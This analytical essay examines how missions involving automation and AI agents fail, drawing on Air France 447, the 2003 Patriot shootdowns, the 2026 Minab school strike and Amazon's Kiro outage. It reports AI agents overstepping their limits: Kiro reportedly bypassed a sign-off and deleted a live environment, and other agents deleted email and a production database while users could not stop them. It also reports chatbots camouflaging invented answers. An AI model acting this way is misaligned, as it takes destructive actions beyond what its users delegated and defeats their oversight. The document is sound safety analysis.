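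This view is useful because it connects a single bad recommendation to a change in the operator's habits, a link that is easily missed when an accident is treated as a chain of separate failures. But the published lists would not clearly catch the drone's fuel problem. A ten-minute-old reading can be accurate, unbiased and stable, and none of the six questions about the machine covers the age of its information. Larwood and colleagues name time-dependency as a perspective that others could add.

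They report applying the method only to the invented example. They do not compare it with STPA or check whether two analysts would find the same failures. They also give no fixed procedure for tracing failures through the diagram, so for now the method is a plausible checklist.

### Explaining accidents and predicting them

Critics often say that the systems view can explain any accident afterwards but predicts very few. STAMP is open to this criticism because it describes accidents as interactions that violate safety constraints, and an investigator can always name a constraint that nobody enforced.

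Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, conclude that Perrow's theory doesn't appear to be falsifiable. A long record without a system accident cannot disprove it, since one may still happen. Analysts can also define a system's boundaries so that a given event does or does not count as a system accident. Writers on the theory disagree about which events count. According to MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000), the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill bore out Perrow's warnings "perfectly". *Accidents, Normal* argues that none of the four was truly a system accident and attributes them to large, avoidable mistakes.

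Hindsight affects professional inspectors too. *Accidents, Normal* describes a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia that government inspectors declared very safe shortly before an accident. Afterwards they returned and called it an accident waiting to happen. The entry also points out that investigators blame the conditions they find after an accident without studying plants that had the same conditions and no accident. The same criticism applies to drift, because organisations routinely cut costs and bend rules, and most of them do not have a major accident.

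Silvast and Kelman reply that people should still teach and use Perrow's theory, because society keeps building dangerous systems as if the theory were false. This is a fair defence of the theory as a warning, but it doesn't make the theory any more useful for distinguishing safe systems from unsafe ones.

STPA offers a better answer because its users have to identify possible causes of an accident before it happens. Leveson reports a 2022 comparison, at a fertiliser plant, of STPA with HAZOP, an older method that looks for deviations from normal operation. A HAZOP team had analysed the plant before it opened and recommended 436 actions, but it missed a problem with a gas valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing about the fire later identified its causes from information available before the plant opened.

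This shows that STPA can find a real hazard in advance, but it is weak evidence that STPA is better than HAZOP. The comparison covered only one plant, and HAZOP had already missed the incident when the STPA team began. If the researchers chose the plant for that reason, the result could not have favored HAZOP. Leveson also doesn't report how many recommendations STPA produced, and a long enough list would include the relevant one. A fairer test would apply both methods to many systems before they start operating, then count how many incidents each method predicted and how many of its warnings were not followed by an incident.

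Rasmussen's model is easier to test. It predicts that people under steady cost pressure will check less even if nobody changes the rules, and that an added safeguard will lead them to take more risk elsewhere. If an organisation that logs its monitoring rate found neither effect, that would count against the model. A later section examines the evidence on whether operators do become less vigilant.

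### Cost and completeness

The other main objection is that the analysis is hard to complete in practice. A mission with five controllers and ten control actions each gives an STPA team 200 combinations to consider (5 × 10 × 4), and the team must then work out how each could come about. That step depends heavily on the analyst's imagination. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal procedure for it, partly to guide new practitioners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. The need for such a procedure suggests that the existing method does not reliably lead to a complete list of scenarios.

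Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA has been much cheaper than traditional methods and that in every comparison it found everything those methods found and more. At the fertiliser plant, the STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team and had less than half the time. But these reports come from the people who developed and teach STPA, and Leveson herself calls for more comparisons of cost and of trained analysts' performance. The plant's STPA team also had over a decade of experience with the method, so its results are a poor guide to what a first analysis would cost a small organisation.

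Dulac and colleagues concede that people usually can't predict every accident scenario in a complex system, but argue that engineers can still prevent whole classes of accident. A ship's designer, for example, doesn't have to foresee every cause of sinking to provide lifeboats. In the Middle East case, a rule that someone must confirm a ship's cargo from a second source before boarding would guard against a false claim from a chatbot, a forger or a tired analyst. This argument is good where people can limit the harm without knowing its cause. It helps less with the drone, because holding back fuel for unforeseen problems shortens every flight.

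Even a thorough analysis goes out of date. At Moerdijk, the belief that the catalyst was harmless was correct when scientists tested it but no longer held later. If a supplier updates the drone's planning software and it begins to propose longer routes, the old fuel calculations may no longer leave enough fuel in reserve, and somebody has to notice that the analysis needs repeating.

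## The view that people and machines fail at working together

The third view of mission failure treats the operator and the agent as one working pair and looks for the failure in what passes between them. For example, a reviewer who sees only an agent's summary can let through far more errors than one who has the full record, and testing the reviewer or the agent alone would not reveal this.

This view overlaps with Leveson's control loops, which include the operator's model of the process. But analysts use her method to find commands that could be unsafe, whereas the question here is whether a person could do the work the machine leaves to them.

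The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter on military teams, argues that nobody can break a team's performance down into its members' individual performances. Its committee doubts that people and AI together will outperform either alone unless the people can understand and predict the AI's behaviour, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in time. These conditions are the committee's judgement, and it concedes that research has not yet measured how much each characteristic of a team matters, which is a serious gap in a theory about what makes teams fail.

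### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known argument for this view is in Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about chemical plants and similar processes. She observed that designers who think operators are unreliable automate every task they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operators. The operators' job is then mostly to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

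Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators write down readings at intervals to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

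A company installs a computer because the computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if the company automated them because human judgement was inadequate, that judgement is a poor test. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task". The company cannot give the job to someone unskilled either. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her point that such a monitor would not know what to look for and would be useless in a takeover.

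Whether a person can check a machine's output depends on how much time they have. Given ten minutes, an analyst can compare a chatbot's answer with a ship's manifest. But checking takes effort, and Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

### How operator and agent lose each other

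Many automated systems have several modes, and the same instruction has different effects in different modes. Suppose a software agent lists proposed changes in one mode and makes them in another. Someone who types "remove the old versions" and expects a list may lose the files. Typing that command is a *mode error*, an action that suits one mode but is taken while the system is in another. An *automation surprise* occurs when the system does something its operator did not expect, often after changing mode without a new command. The researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied both problems, which arise when operators lose track of what the machine is doing.

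People who work well together avoid much of this through *common ground*, the knowledge about the task and each other that they share and know they share. A nurse relies on it when handing a surgeon the next instrument before being asked. The National Academies committee uses the related term "shared mental models" for what lets team members anticipate each other's needs. An agent can contribute if it is *predictable*, so that the operator can tell what it will do next. Gary Klein and co-authors add that people must also be able to see what an automated partner is doing (it must be *observable*) and change it (it must be *directable*).

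Agents are often least observable when they are close to failing. For example, a fault in a reactor might make the controller open a half-open cooling valve by another five percentage points every hour to hold the temperature. The temperature stays on target for ten hours, until the valve is fully open. Then the controller can no longer compensate, and the temperature starts to climb. An operator who watches only the temperature gets no warning before this, even though the valve has been opening steadily for ten hours.

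Bainbridge described this effect as automation camouflaging a failure, and concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously". A chatbot can also camouflage its limits by wording an invented answer as confidently as a well-supported one. The accounts of the ship case give no sign that the false answer looked different from a true one.

When the agent reaches its limit, it hands over a process that has already gone wrong. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who takes over from a machine in an emergency has to act without that preparation, possibly with skills that have faded over months of watching.

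The emergency also uses up the operator's time. Say a process becomes unrecoverable after 60 seconds, and the operator needs 40 seconds to understand the problem and 10 to correct it, which leaves 10 to spare. If the same fault also triggers five messages that take 4 seconds each to read, the operator needs 70 seconds and is too late.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the flight from its recorders, which search teams took almost two years to recover. An autopilot has very limited autonomy, since it selects control movements but not destinations, yet its handover to the crew shows every part of the problem.

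At about 2:00 UTC, the captain listened while one copilot briefed the other, then left for a planned rest. The copilot at the controls had 807 hours on this type of aircraft, and the one monitoring him had 4,479. The captain had implicitly chosen the less experienced man as his stand-in but did not say so with both copilots present. At 2:08, the copilots turned the aircraft 12 degrees left, probably to avoid weather, and slowed slightly.

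At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The flight-control computers switched from "normal law", which protects the aircraft against stalling, to an "alternate law" without that protection. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The pilot flying said "I have the controls", countered a roll to the right with large stick movements, and pulled the nose up. A stall warning sounded briefly. Within seconds the aircraft was climbing steeply and losing speed.

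Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the monitoring pilot correctly said "we've lost the speeds" and began to read out the messages on the central display. The messages listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust and the change of control law, but none showed that the computers had detected inconsistent speed measurements. One message gave a maximum speed and no minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. Neither pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure.

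By 2:10:36 the speed on the left-hand display was valid again and showed 223 knots, about 50 less than before. The monitoring pilot had noticed the climb and told the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

At 2:10:47 the flight director, a pair of green bars that show a pilot which way to steer, came back. Until the disconnection it had guided the aircraft to hold its cruising altitude, but it now indicated a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. Small text on the display showed the new mode, and neither pilot read it out. The BEA thinks the pilot flying probably followed the bars, believing they would keep the aircraft level. If so, this was a textbook mode error, but the BEA had to infer it because the recorder did not store the position of the bars.

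Four seconds later the stall warning started again and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. Neither pilot mentioned the warning, and they may not have taken it in, because another alert had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds. At about 2:11:06 all three speed displays agreed again. The fault that had caused the handover was over within about a minute, but by then the aircraft was near 38,000 feet, far too slow and about to fall.

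The captain returned at 2:11:42, after the monitoring pilot had briefly taken control and the pilot flying had taken it back without a word. The aircraft was now falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. Then the stall warning stopped, although the stall was at its worst. The warning depends on readings of the wing's angle to the air, which the computers are designed to reject when the measured speed is below 60 knots. When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he reacted by pulling the nose back up, and the warning stopped. The captain had to make sense of this after missing the first minute and a half.

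The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The BEA concluded that the crew probably never understood that they had suffered only a temporary loss of airspeed information.

This accident also supports the faulty-part view. Air France had already started to replace this model of probe, and had modified its first aircraft on 30 May, the day before the flight left Rio. The pilot's inputs were clearly a fault too, although the BEA could not choose between several explanations for why he kept pulling up. Crews in earlier incidents had lost their airspeed readings in the same way and stayed close to their flight path. The handover was therefore survivable, and its design alone does not explain the crash.

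But those earlier crews had coped without doing what the designers expected. In the cruise incidents that the BEA studied, no crew had carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, and almost all the crews that heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. The aviation industry had assumed that pilots would first steady the aircraft and then quickly diagnose the fault. On flight 447, the crew did neither, and each failure made the other harder to correct. Testing the autopilot and the pilots' usual skills separately would probably not have exposed this problem. The accident supports the view that the handover itself needed study, although it involved three pilots and an aircraft rather than one person and one machine, and one copilot could not easily see what the other was doing with his stick.

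### A taxonomy from 695 incidents

The A330's crew were trained professionals and its autopilot had a fixed function. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, looked for similar breakdowns among people who use AI agents, most of whom have no such training. They started with 3,754 records from two public collections of AI incidents, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, as of 17 June 2026. They searched for 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles, and found 979 records, or 950 without duplicates. After reading the sources behind each record, they removed 255 that involved no real agent, no actual harm, or no failure between the agent and the people using or encountering it, which left 695.

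To see what the searches had missed, they screened 280 of the remaining records and found 23 more that qualified. At that rate, the searches would have missed about 230 incidents in total, so the corpus holds roughly three-quarters of the qualifying incidents in the two collections. All 23 fitted the existing categories.

Two of the researchers built those categories from 200 randomly chosen incidents and revised them with the team over more than sixteen rounds. They sorted failures by three stages: while the agent works, once something has gone wrong, and over long use. They also coded the agent's autonomy as "low" if the user took part in each of its contributions and "high" if it acted by itself between the times the user was involved. When the two coded 139 incidents separately, they agreed well on the failure modes (kappas of 0.74 to 0.93) and almost perfectly on autonomy (0.95).

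| Stage | Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the work | Unclear role: people don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it acts | 63 | 25 |
| | Unclear provenance: people can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility: users can't see what the agent is doing or will do next | 19 | 19 |
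| | Insufficient control: users can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 |
| | Boundary violation: the agent goes beyond what the user meant to delegate | 170 | 91 |
| When something is wrong | Undetected failure: nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 114 | 38 |
| | No timely intervention: people see the problem too late to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| | Failed intervention or handoff: an attempt to stop the agent or take over doesn't work | 25 | 17 |
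| | No effective repair: people can't undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Behavioural drift: the agent moves away from its role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 |
| | Overextended authority: permission for one purpose spreads to others | 16 | 28 |
| | Unhealthy dependency: users lean on the agent for support, judgement or supervision | 49 | 5 |

An incident can appear in several rows. The counts add up to 1,142, or about 1.6 failure modes per incident. CNN published the ship story after the researchers copied the collections, but the incident would probably fit under unclear provenance at low autonomy.

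All 12 modes occurred at both levels of autonomy, but in different forms. At low autonomy, an undetected failure was typically a document with errors, such as Deloitte's A$440,000 report for an Australian government department, which included invented references. At high autonomy, an agent from the company Lovable wrote a login check that let in the people it should have blocked, and more than 170 applications went live with it.

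Attempts to intervene show a similar difference. Users of the chatbot Replika complained that its sexual advances continued after they had rejected them. A Meta employee watched an agent delete her email and could not stop it from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and shut the agent down, it had permanently deleted more than 200 messages. In another case, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds, far less time than the crew of flight 447 had to respond.

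The counts reflect what journalists and others reported and what the two collections recorded, not how often each failure happens. "No timely intervention" appears nine times as often at high autonomy as at low, but nobody knows how many tasks agents carried out at each level, so the ratio is not a reliable measure of risk. Companies also catch many failures internally and never publish them. Wang and colleagues say they draw no conclusions from the sizes of the counts.

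The finding about the 12 modes is also weaker than it sounds. A single incident in each cell could have produced it. The researchers derived the categories from incidents that were 65% low-autonomy, and kept adjusting them until every incident fitted. They acknowledge that this partly explains why the high-autonomy cases needed no category of their own. Most of those cases are also more recent, so some differences between them and the low-autonomy cases may come from newer products rather than greater autonomy.

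The taxonomy also can't settle which of the three views is right. Wang and colleagues argue that what a person can see, stop and undo depends on how the agent is set up as well as on the underlying model. That is plausible, and it would mean that lowering the autonomy level changes the form of a failure without ruling it out. But they excluded failures that arose outside the interaction, so the corpus can't show what share of all failures comes from it. Some of the cases they kept also look like ordinary model errors. In one case, a student asked an image tool to make her portrait more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. The missing evidence is a comparison of the same model on the same task under different set-ups, which they propose as future work.

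### Whether the machine is a teammate

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling such a machine a teammate. He argues that the word raises expectations designers cannot meet and may mislead and disappoint users. He prefers terms such as "supertools" or "active appliances", which make clear that the system serves people's goals and that people stay in control.

The National Academies committee concedes that current AI falls well short of a good teammate, but defends the term. It distinguishes equipment that only helps a soldier, such as a map or helmet, from a system with some autonomy whose work and the soldier's depend on each other. Somebody has to coordinate that work, whatever the machine is called. The committee gives the example of the 2021 apartment building collapse in Surfside, Florida, where people searched the rubble with dogs and drones. The rescuers had to coordinate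 with both, even though neither searched as a person would or had a person's authority. The committee also notes that more capable technology needs more coordination, and it wants humans to stay in charge.

The reply is right about coordination, but it doesn't resolve Shneiderman's worry. A designer could meet all four of the committee's conditions and still sell the product as a supertool. The word "teammate" may also do harm if it leads an operator to assume that the machine will report its own problems, as a good colleague would. The computers on flight 447 detected the inconsistent speeds but displayed no message identifying the problem.

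A test pilot who supervised an autonomous combat aircraft for the US Air Force said in War on the Rocks that the job felt like handling a dog. On the first live flight of the aircraft's autonomy software, the agent only had to hold an altitude and a speed and stay inside an area on the map. It made an inappropriate turn, so the pilot overrode it and sent it to a preplanned heading to reduce the risk of a collision.

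The pilot accepts that agents will surprise people, because part of their value is finding solutions nobody expected, and crews who reject everything they don't understand will waste that value. Bainbridge argued instead that when a person must check a machine's decisions in detail, the machine should decide by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. The pilot's proposal needs crews who can tell a clever surprise from a malfunction, and the pilot says no existing guidance teaches them how. Combat crews also won't have an expert on call to help judge what the agent is doing, as the test flight did. Until there is guidance on this, Bainbridge's rule is safer wherever a mistake could kill people.

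## Do missions fail when every step was acceptable?

On the faulty-part view, a close enough look at a failed mission should reveal a mistake or a broken part. On the other two views, a mission can fail even when everyone followed the rules and made sensible use of what they knew. This section tests these views against three failures: American missiles that brought down allied aircraft in 2003, American missiles that hit an Iranian school in 2026, and an outage at Amazon's cloud business.

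An investigator can ask whether each step broke a rule in force at the time. A broader test is whether the step was locally acceptable, which also depends on the training and information of whoever took it. An official who leaves a known defect unrepaired, for example, may break no rule and still act unacceptably. A part can also fail even if every human decision was sound, as when a radio stops working in flight, and that would support the faulty-part view.

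### Judging a step when the outcome is known

People who know that a decision ended badly judge it more harshly than people who don't. In a 1991 study in the medical journal JAMA, Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to review cases in which a patient was harmed. Some reviewers read that the injury was temporary and others that it was permanent, but the description of the care was the same. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

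Kamin and Rachlinski found a similar effect in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), where people judged a city's decision about whether to pay for a precaution against flooding. Among those who judged it in advance, 24% thought the city should take the precaution. Among those who learned that the city had not taken it and that a flood had followed, 57% thought the city had been negligent.

An outcome can be evidence, since a flood may show that the risk was higher than people believed. But the anaesthetists already had the facts about the care, and they could learn little more about the quality of the care from how long an injury lasted. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. The closely related tendency to judge a decision by its result is often called *outcome bias*. Accident investigators are susceptible to both.

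Asking whether a step broke a written rule gives some protection against hindsight bias, because the rule existed before the accident. The protection is weaker when the rule only requires reasonable care. Investigators also search harder for breaches after a disaster than after a success, so they find more of them.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them by how they fly, and launches missiles at those classified as threats. In some modes the crew orders each launch, and in others the computer launches unless the crew intervenes.

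On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both men on board. The UK Ministry of Defence's published summary of its inquiry (2004) describes a series of earlier decisions that led to the launch. The Patriot computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters, were very broad because they covered types from around the world. The Army had deployed the battery before its communications equipment arrived. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery, and could not see the wider picture of nearby aircraft. They also lacked one of the two sets of codes for asking an aircraft to identify itself.

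The Tornado's transponder should have answered the other set. It had worked when ground engineers checked it, but the inquiry thought it had probably failed later without warning the aircrew. As the Tornado descended towards its base, its path matched the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the battery's screen showed a missile coming straight at the battery crew. They had about a minute to decide what to do. They asked for identification, got no answer and fired.

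Firing was acceptable when taken by itself, because the rules of engagement allowed self-defence against an object that met the criteria, and the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the Patriot crew had waited, but waiting could have killed them if the object had been a missile. The aircrew also had no reason to doubt their transponder.

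Deploying the battery without its communications equipment is harder to justify. The inquiry treated it as a contributory factor, along with the broad criteria and the rules of engagement. But commanders at war often have to choose between an incomplete defence and no defence at all.

The least acceptable decision was probably made long before the war, when officials who knew about a defect in the system for identifying friendly aircraft put off fixing it. The US Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in January 2005 that the system had performed very poorly. Training exercises had already shown the problem, and the board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting repair. The officials who delayed the repair had information that the crew in Kuwait lacked.

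The board also criticised an operating method designed for heavy missile attacks, in which the computer handled most tasks and crews learned to trust it. In Iraq, Patriot units faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would be false. This estimate is somewhat high because many flights never came near a battery. It still shows how training suited to heavy missile attacks could be wrong for a war with few missiles and many friendly flights, even if the computer's error rate was the same.

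On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how a false ballistic-missile track appeared and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" to prepare for a possible launch. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. On this account, the order was a reasonable preparation and automatic mode was a normal setting, but together they caused the launch.

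The transponder had failed in the Tornado case, and a false radar track appeared in the Navy case. Without these faults the pilots would probably have lived, which lends some support to the faulty-part view. But air defence has to cope with broken transponders, since some will always fail in a war with thousands of flights. A battery with narrower criteria or a link to the wider air picture could have avoided shooting down the Tornado even with its transponder broken.

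That favours the view that control of the whole system was lost, because the crew had a wrong model of what was in the sky and nobody had given them the feedback to correct it. The teamwork view explains why having people in the loop helped so little. The crew were supposed to check the computer, but almost all their evidence came from it. They asked for one independent signal, the transponder's reply, and it was missing for an innocent reason.

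### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cites a higher toll from Iranian state media of at least 168 children and 14 teachers.

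The US military has investigated the strike but had not released its report by mid-October. Investigators sent their findings in April to Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the attack, according to KEYT. An official said the later delay was due to the need for further examination, because the failures behind the strike went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that officials considered the investigation nearly complete, while the Pentagon still called it ongoing. On the record, Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, had told Congress only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. Everything else about the findings comes from people who spoke to journalists, mostly anonymously.

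In a report dated 14 September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court requires. The mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, so it had no official American account of how the school became a target.

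The best available sources for that are press reports. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former officials. KSL's article and The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relay accounts from CNN's sources. The table lists the steps these reports describe.

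| Step | Who describes it | Was it locally acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence staff kept the site listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although walls had separated the school from the base by 2017. | Officials and satellite images, in NDTV | Unknown. It depends on how often staff had to review old entries. |
| In 2019, analysts noted the changes in a system with no connection to the main targeting database. | Officials, in NDTV | Probably, unless the analysts also had a duty to get the main database corrected. |
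| Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information. | Two people briefed on preliminary findings, in KSL | Yes, if nothing showed that the information was old. |
| Senior officials ignored repeated warnings to verify old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency". | Three sources, in The New Arab | No, if the sources are right. |
| No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. | Officials, in NDTV | Internal policy allowed it, because this review was not mandatory. |

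The most important conflict between the accounts is about warnings. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images. CNN's sources say the software for developing targets contained alerts about old intelligence. Such an alert would have given reviewers a reason to doubt the target, so both accounts can be right only if the reviewers didn't see the alerts or had learned to disregard them. No account gives the number of targets the software flagged. If it flagged half of all targets, an alert on the school would not have stood out, but if it flagged ten, ignoring one is very hard to excuse.

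Even the age of the imagery is uncertain. NDTV cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. But NDTV also describes commercial images from 2018 that show a football pitch and brightly painted walls, which should also have been visible in images from 2019. Either the military's images were older than reported, or somebody saw the school in them and did not recognise it, which would be a different mistake from using outdated images.

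#### What Maven did

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines more than 150 sources of data and helps commanders plan strikes. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target, though early reports had suspected one. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help select weapons. None of this shows that a machine decided to attack a school, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out.

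The dispute is about who was supposed to notice that the data were old. Officials told Bloomberg that some military personnel expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for finding deficiencies in them, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both statements can be true, in which case the personnel relied on a check that nobody had asked the software to perform. Former officials in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) similarly say that the military's AI systems largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

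After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. The changes show that such a check was technically possible within months. Concluding from them that Maven was defective in February would be another case of hindsight, because people often respond to an accident by adding safeguards that no earlier requirement had called for.

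#### Whether the strike broke a rule

The law of war requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* raised concerns that the United States had failed in this duty, and the UN mission concluded that it had. According to NDTV, the mission also said the failure "went beyond negligence".

American doctrine is less strict about individual checks. Target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, is optional, according to The Decoder, although one former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it. An officer could therefore skip vetting and still follow internal procedure while the military as a whole broke the law. Whether the military did break the law depends largely on what counts as "feasible".

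US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Nobody could compare satellite images that fast, but analysts could have done most of the work earlier, because the school was a planned target at a fixed location. If each comparison took an hour, which is a guess, 25 analysts could check 1,000 targets in one 40-hour week. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's urgency had shortened the time for finalising targets. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team from ten to one. But the United States chose when to start the war and how many people to employ on such checks, so it can't easily cite a lack of time or staff as proof that checking was not feasible.

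This makes Minab the clearest case of a broken rule. The legal finding does not depend on the anonymous accounts of ignored warnings, but the breach would be more serious if the official report confirmed them.

On the faulty-part view, the explanation is simply that one database entry was wrong and correcting it would have spared the school. Someone who thinks control of the whole system was lost would ask why there was no channel for the correction. In terms of Leveson's control loops, the analysts produced the feedback in 2019, but it never reached the people choosing targets. On the teamwork view, the decisive failure was that operators relied on Maven for a check its maker had not promised.

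The number of civilian sites with outdated entries among the first 1,000 targets would help to choose between these explanations. If the school was the only one, the case looks like a rare bad record, but if there were dozens, correcting this entry would have saved these children and left people at the other sites at risk. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the UN investigators also found that US forces had acted recklessly before hitting a sports centre in Lamerd. That makes a wider problem more likely, but recklessness at two sites doesn't show that the same kind of data error occurred at both.

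### The Kiro outage at Amazon

Amazon's coding agent Kiro can change software and the systems it runs on. Wang and colleagues, relying on a press account, report that Kiro was given a bug to fix, inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the two-person sign-off required for changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, two months after it happened, citing people familiar with it. In its account, engineers let Kiro make the changes, and the agent decided the best solution was to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in.

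Amazon published a rebuttal within a day or so. It attributed the outage to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (the set of permissions the agent was using). Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or with a manual change. It stressed that the outage was limited to one geographic region and one service, Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending. It said it had since introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

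That last point complicates the claim that Kiro bypassed a required sign-off. If peer review became mandatory only after the outage, two-person approval may have been normal practice rather than a rule, and Kiro had no requirement to bypass. If the requirement already existed, someone or something broke it, which the misconfigured role made possible. Amazon's statement could also mean that it extended an existing rule to cases the rule had missed. Only the company's internal policy from December 2025 would settle this.

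Giving Kiro the bug was probably acceptable, since Amazon wanted its engineers to use the tool. The misconfigured role was a mistake by Amazon's own account, but the engineer who started the task may not have made it or known about it. The agent's permissions allowed it to delete a live environment, but they are a poor standard for judging the deletion. A competent engineer with the same permissions would normally check what else depended on the environment before deleting it. Neither account shows whether Kiro had the information it needed to check this.

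Amazon correctly argues that a person with the same permissions could have caused the outage by deleting the environment by hand. But this doesn't settle much, because the risk depends on how often engineers would do so compared with an agent. If, hypothetically, one engineer in 10,000 would choose deletion for such a bug and one agent run in 100 would, the same loose permission would be 100 times as dangerous with the agent. Neither Amazon nor its critics have published real rates.

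Amazon's explanation fits the faulty-part view because it blames a permission setting. Critics who blame the agent instead hold the same view. The case also fits the loss-of-control view, because Amazon's limits on changes to live systems depended on permissions set for people, and Kiro received those permissions when it acted on a person's behalf. The teamwork view is harder to assess, since no public account covers what the engineer saw or whether there was time to intervene.

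### How many cases contain a broken rule

The Minab case very probably involved a broken rule, if one accepts the UN mission's legal finding. The Kiro outage also involved one if two-person approval was already compulsory. The press account suggests it was, but Amazon's statement leaves this unclear. The published Patriot reports criticise many decisions but do not identify a clear breach that caused the Tornado's loss.

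These cases weakly support the claim that missions fail when every step was acceptable. The Tornado case comes closest, but even there officials had left a known defect unrepaired. The cases better support the narrower claim that the person nearest the harm can act acceptably in a mission that fails. The Patriot crew did, and the Amazon engineer may have. In the Chinese ship case, the commanders who sent the aircraft may also have followed their rules.

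Finding a breach doesn't show that it caused the failure. Suppose an investigator examines 40 decisions behind a mission, and in ordinary work 5% of decisions break some rule. The chance of finding at least one breach is then 1 − 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or about 87%, even if the mission succeeded. This assumes breaches are independent. If they cluster in badly run units, the chance is lower. Investigators who study only failures will still find a breach in most of them and may take it for the cause.

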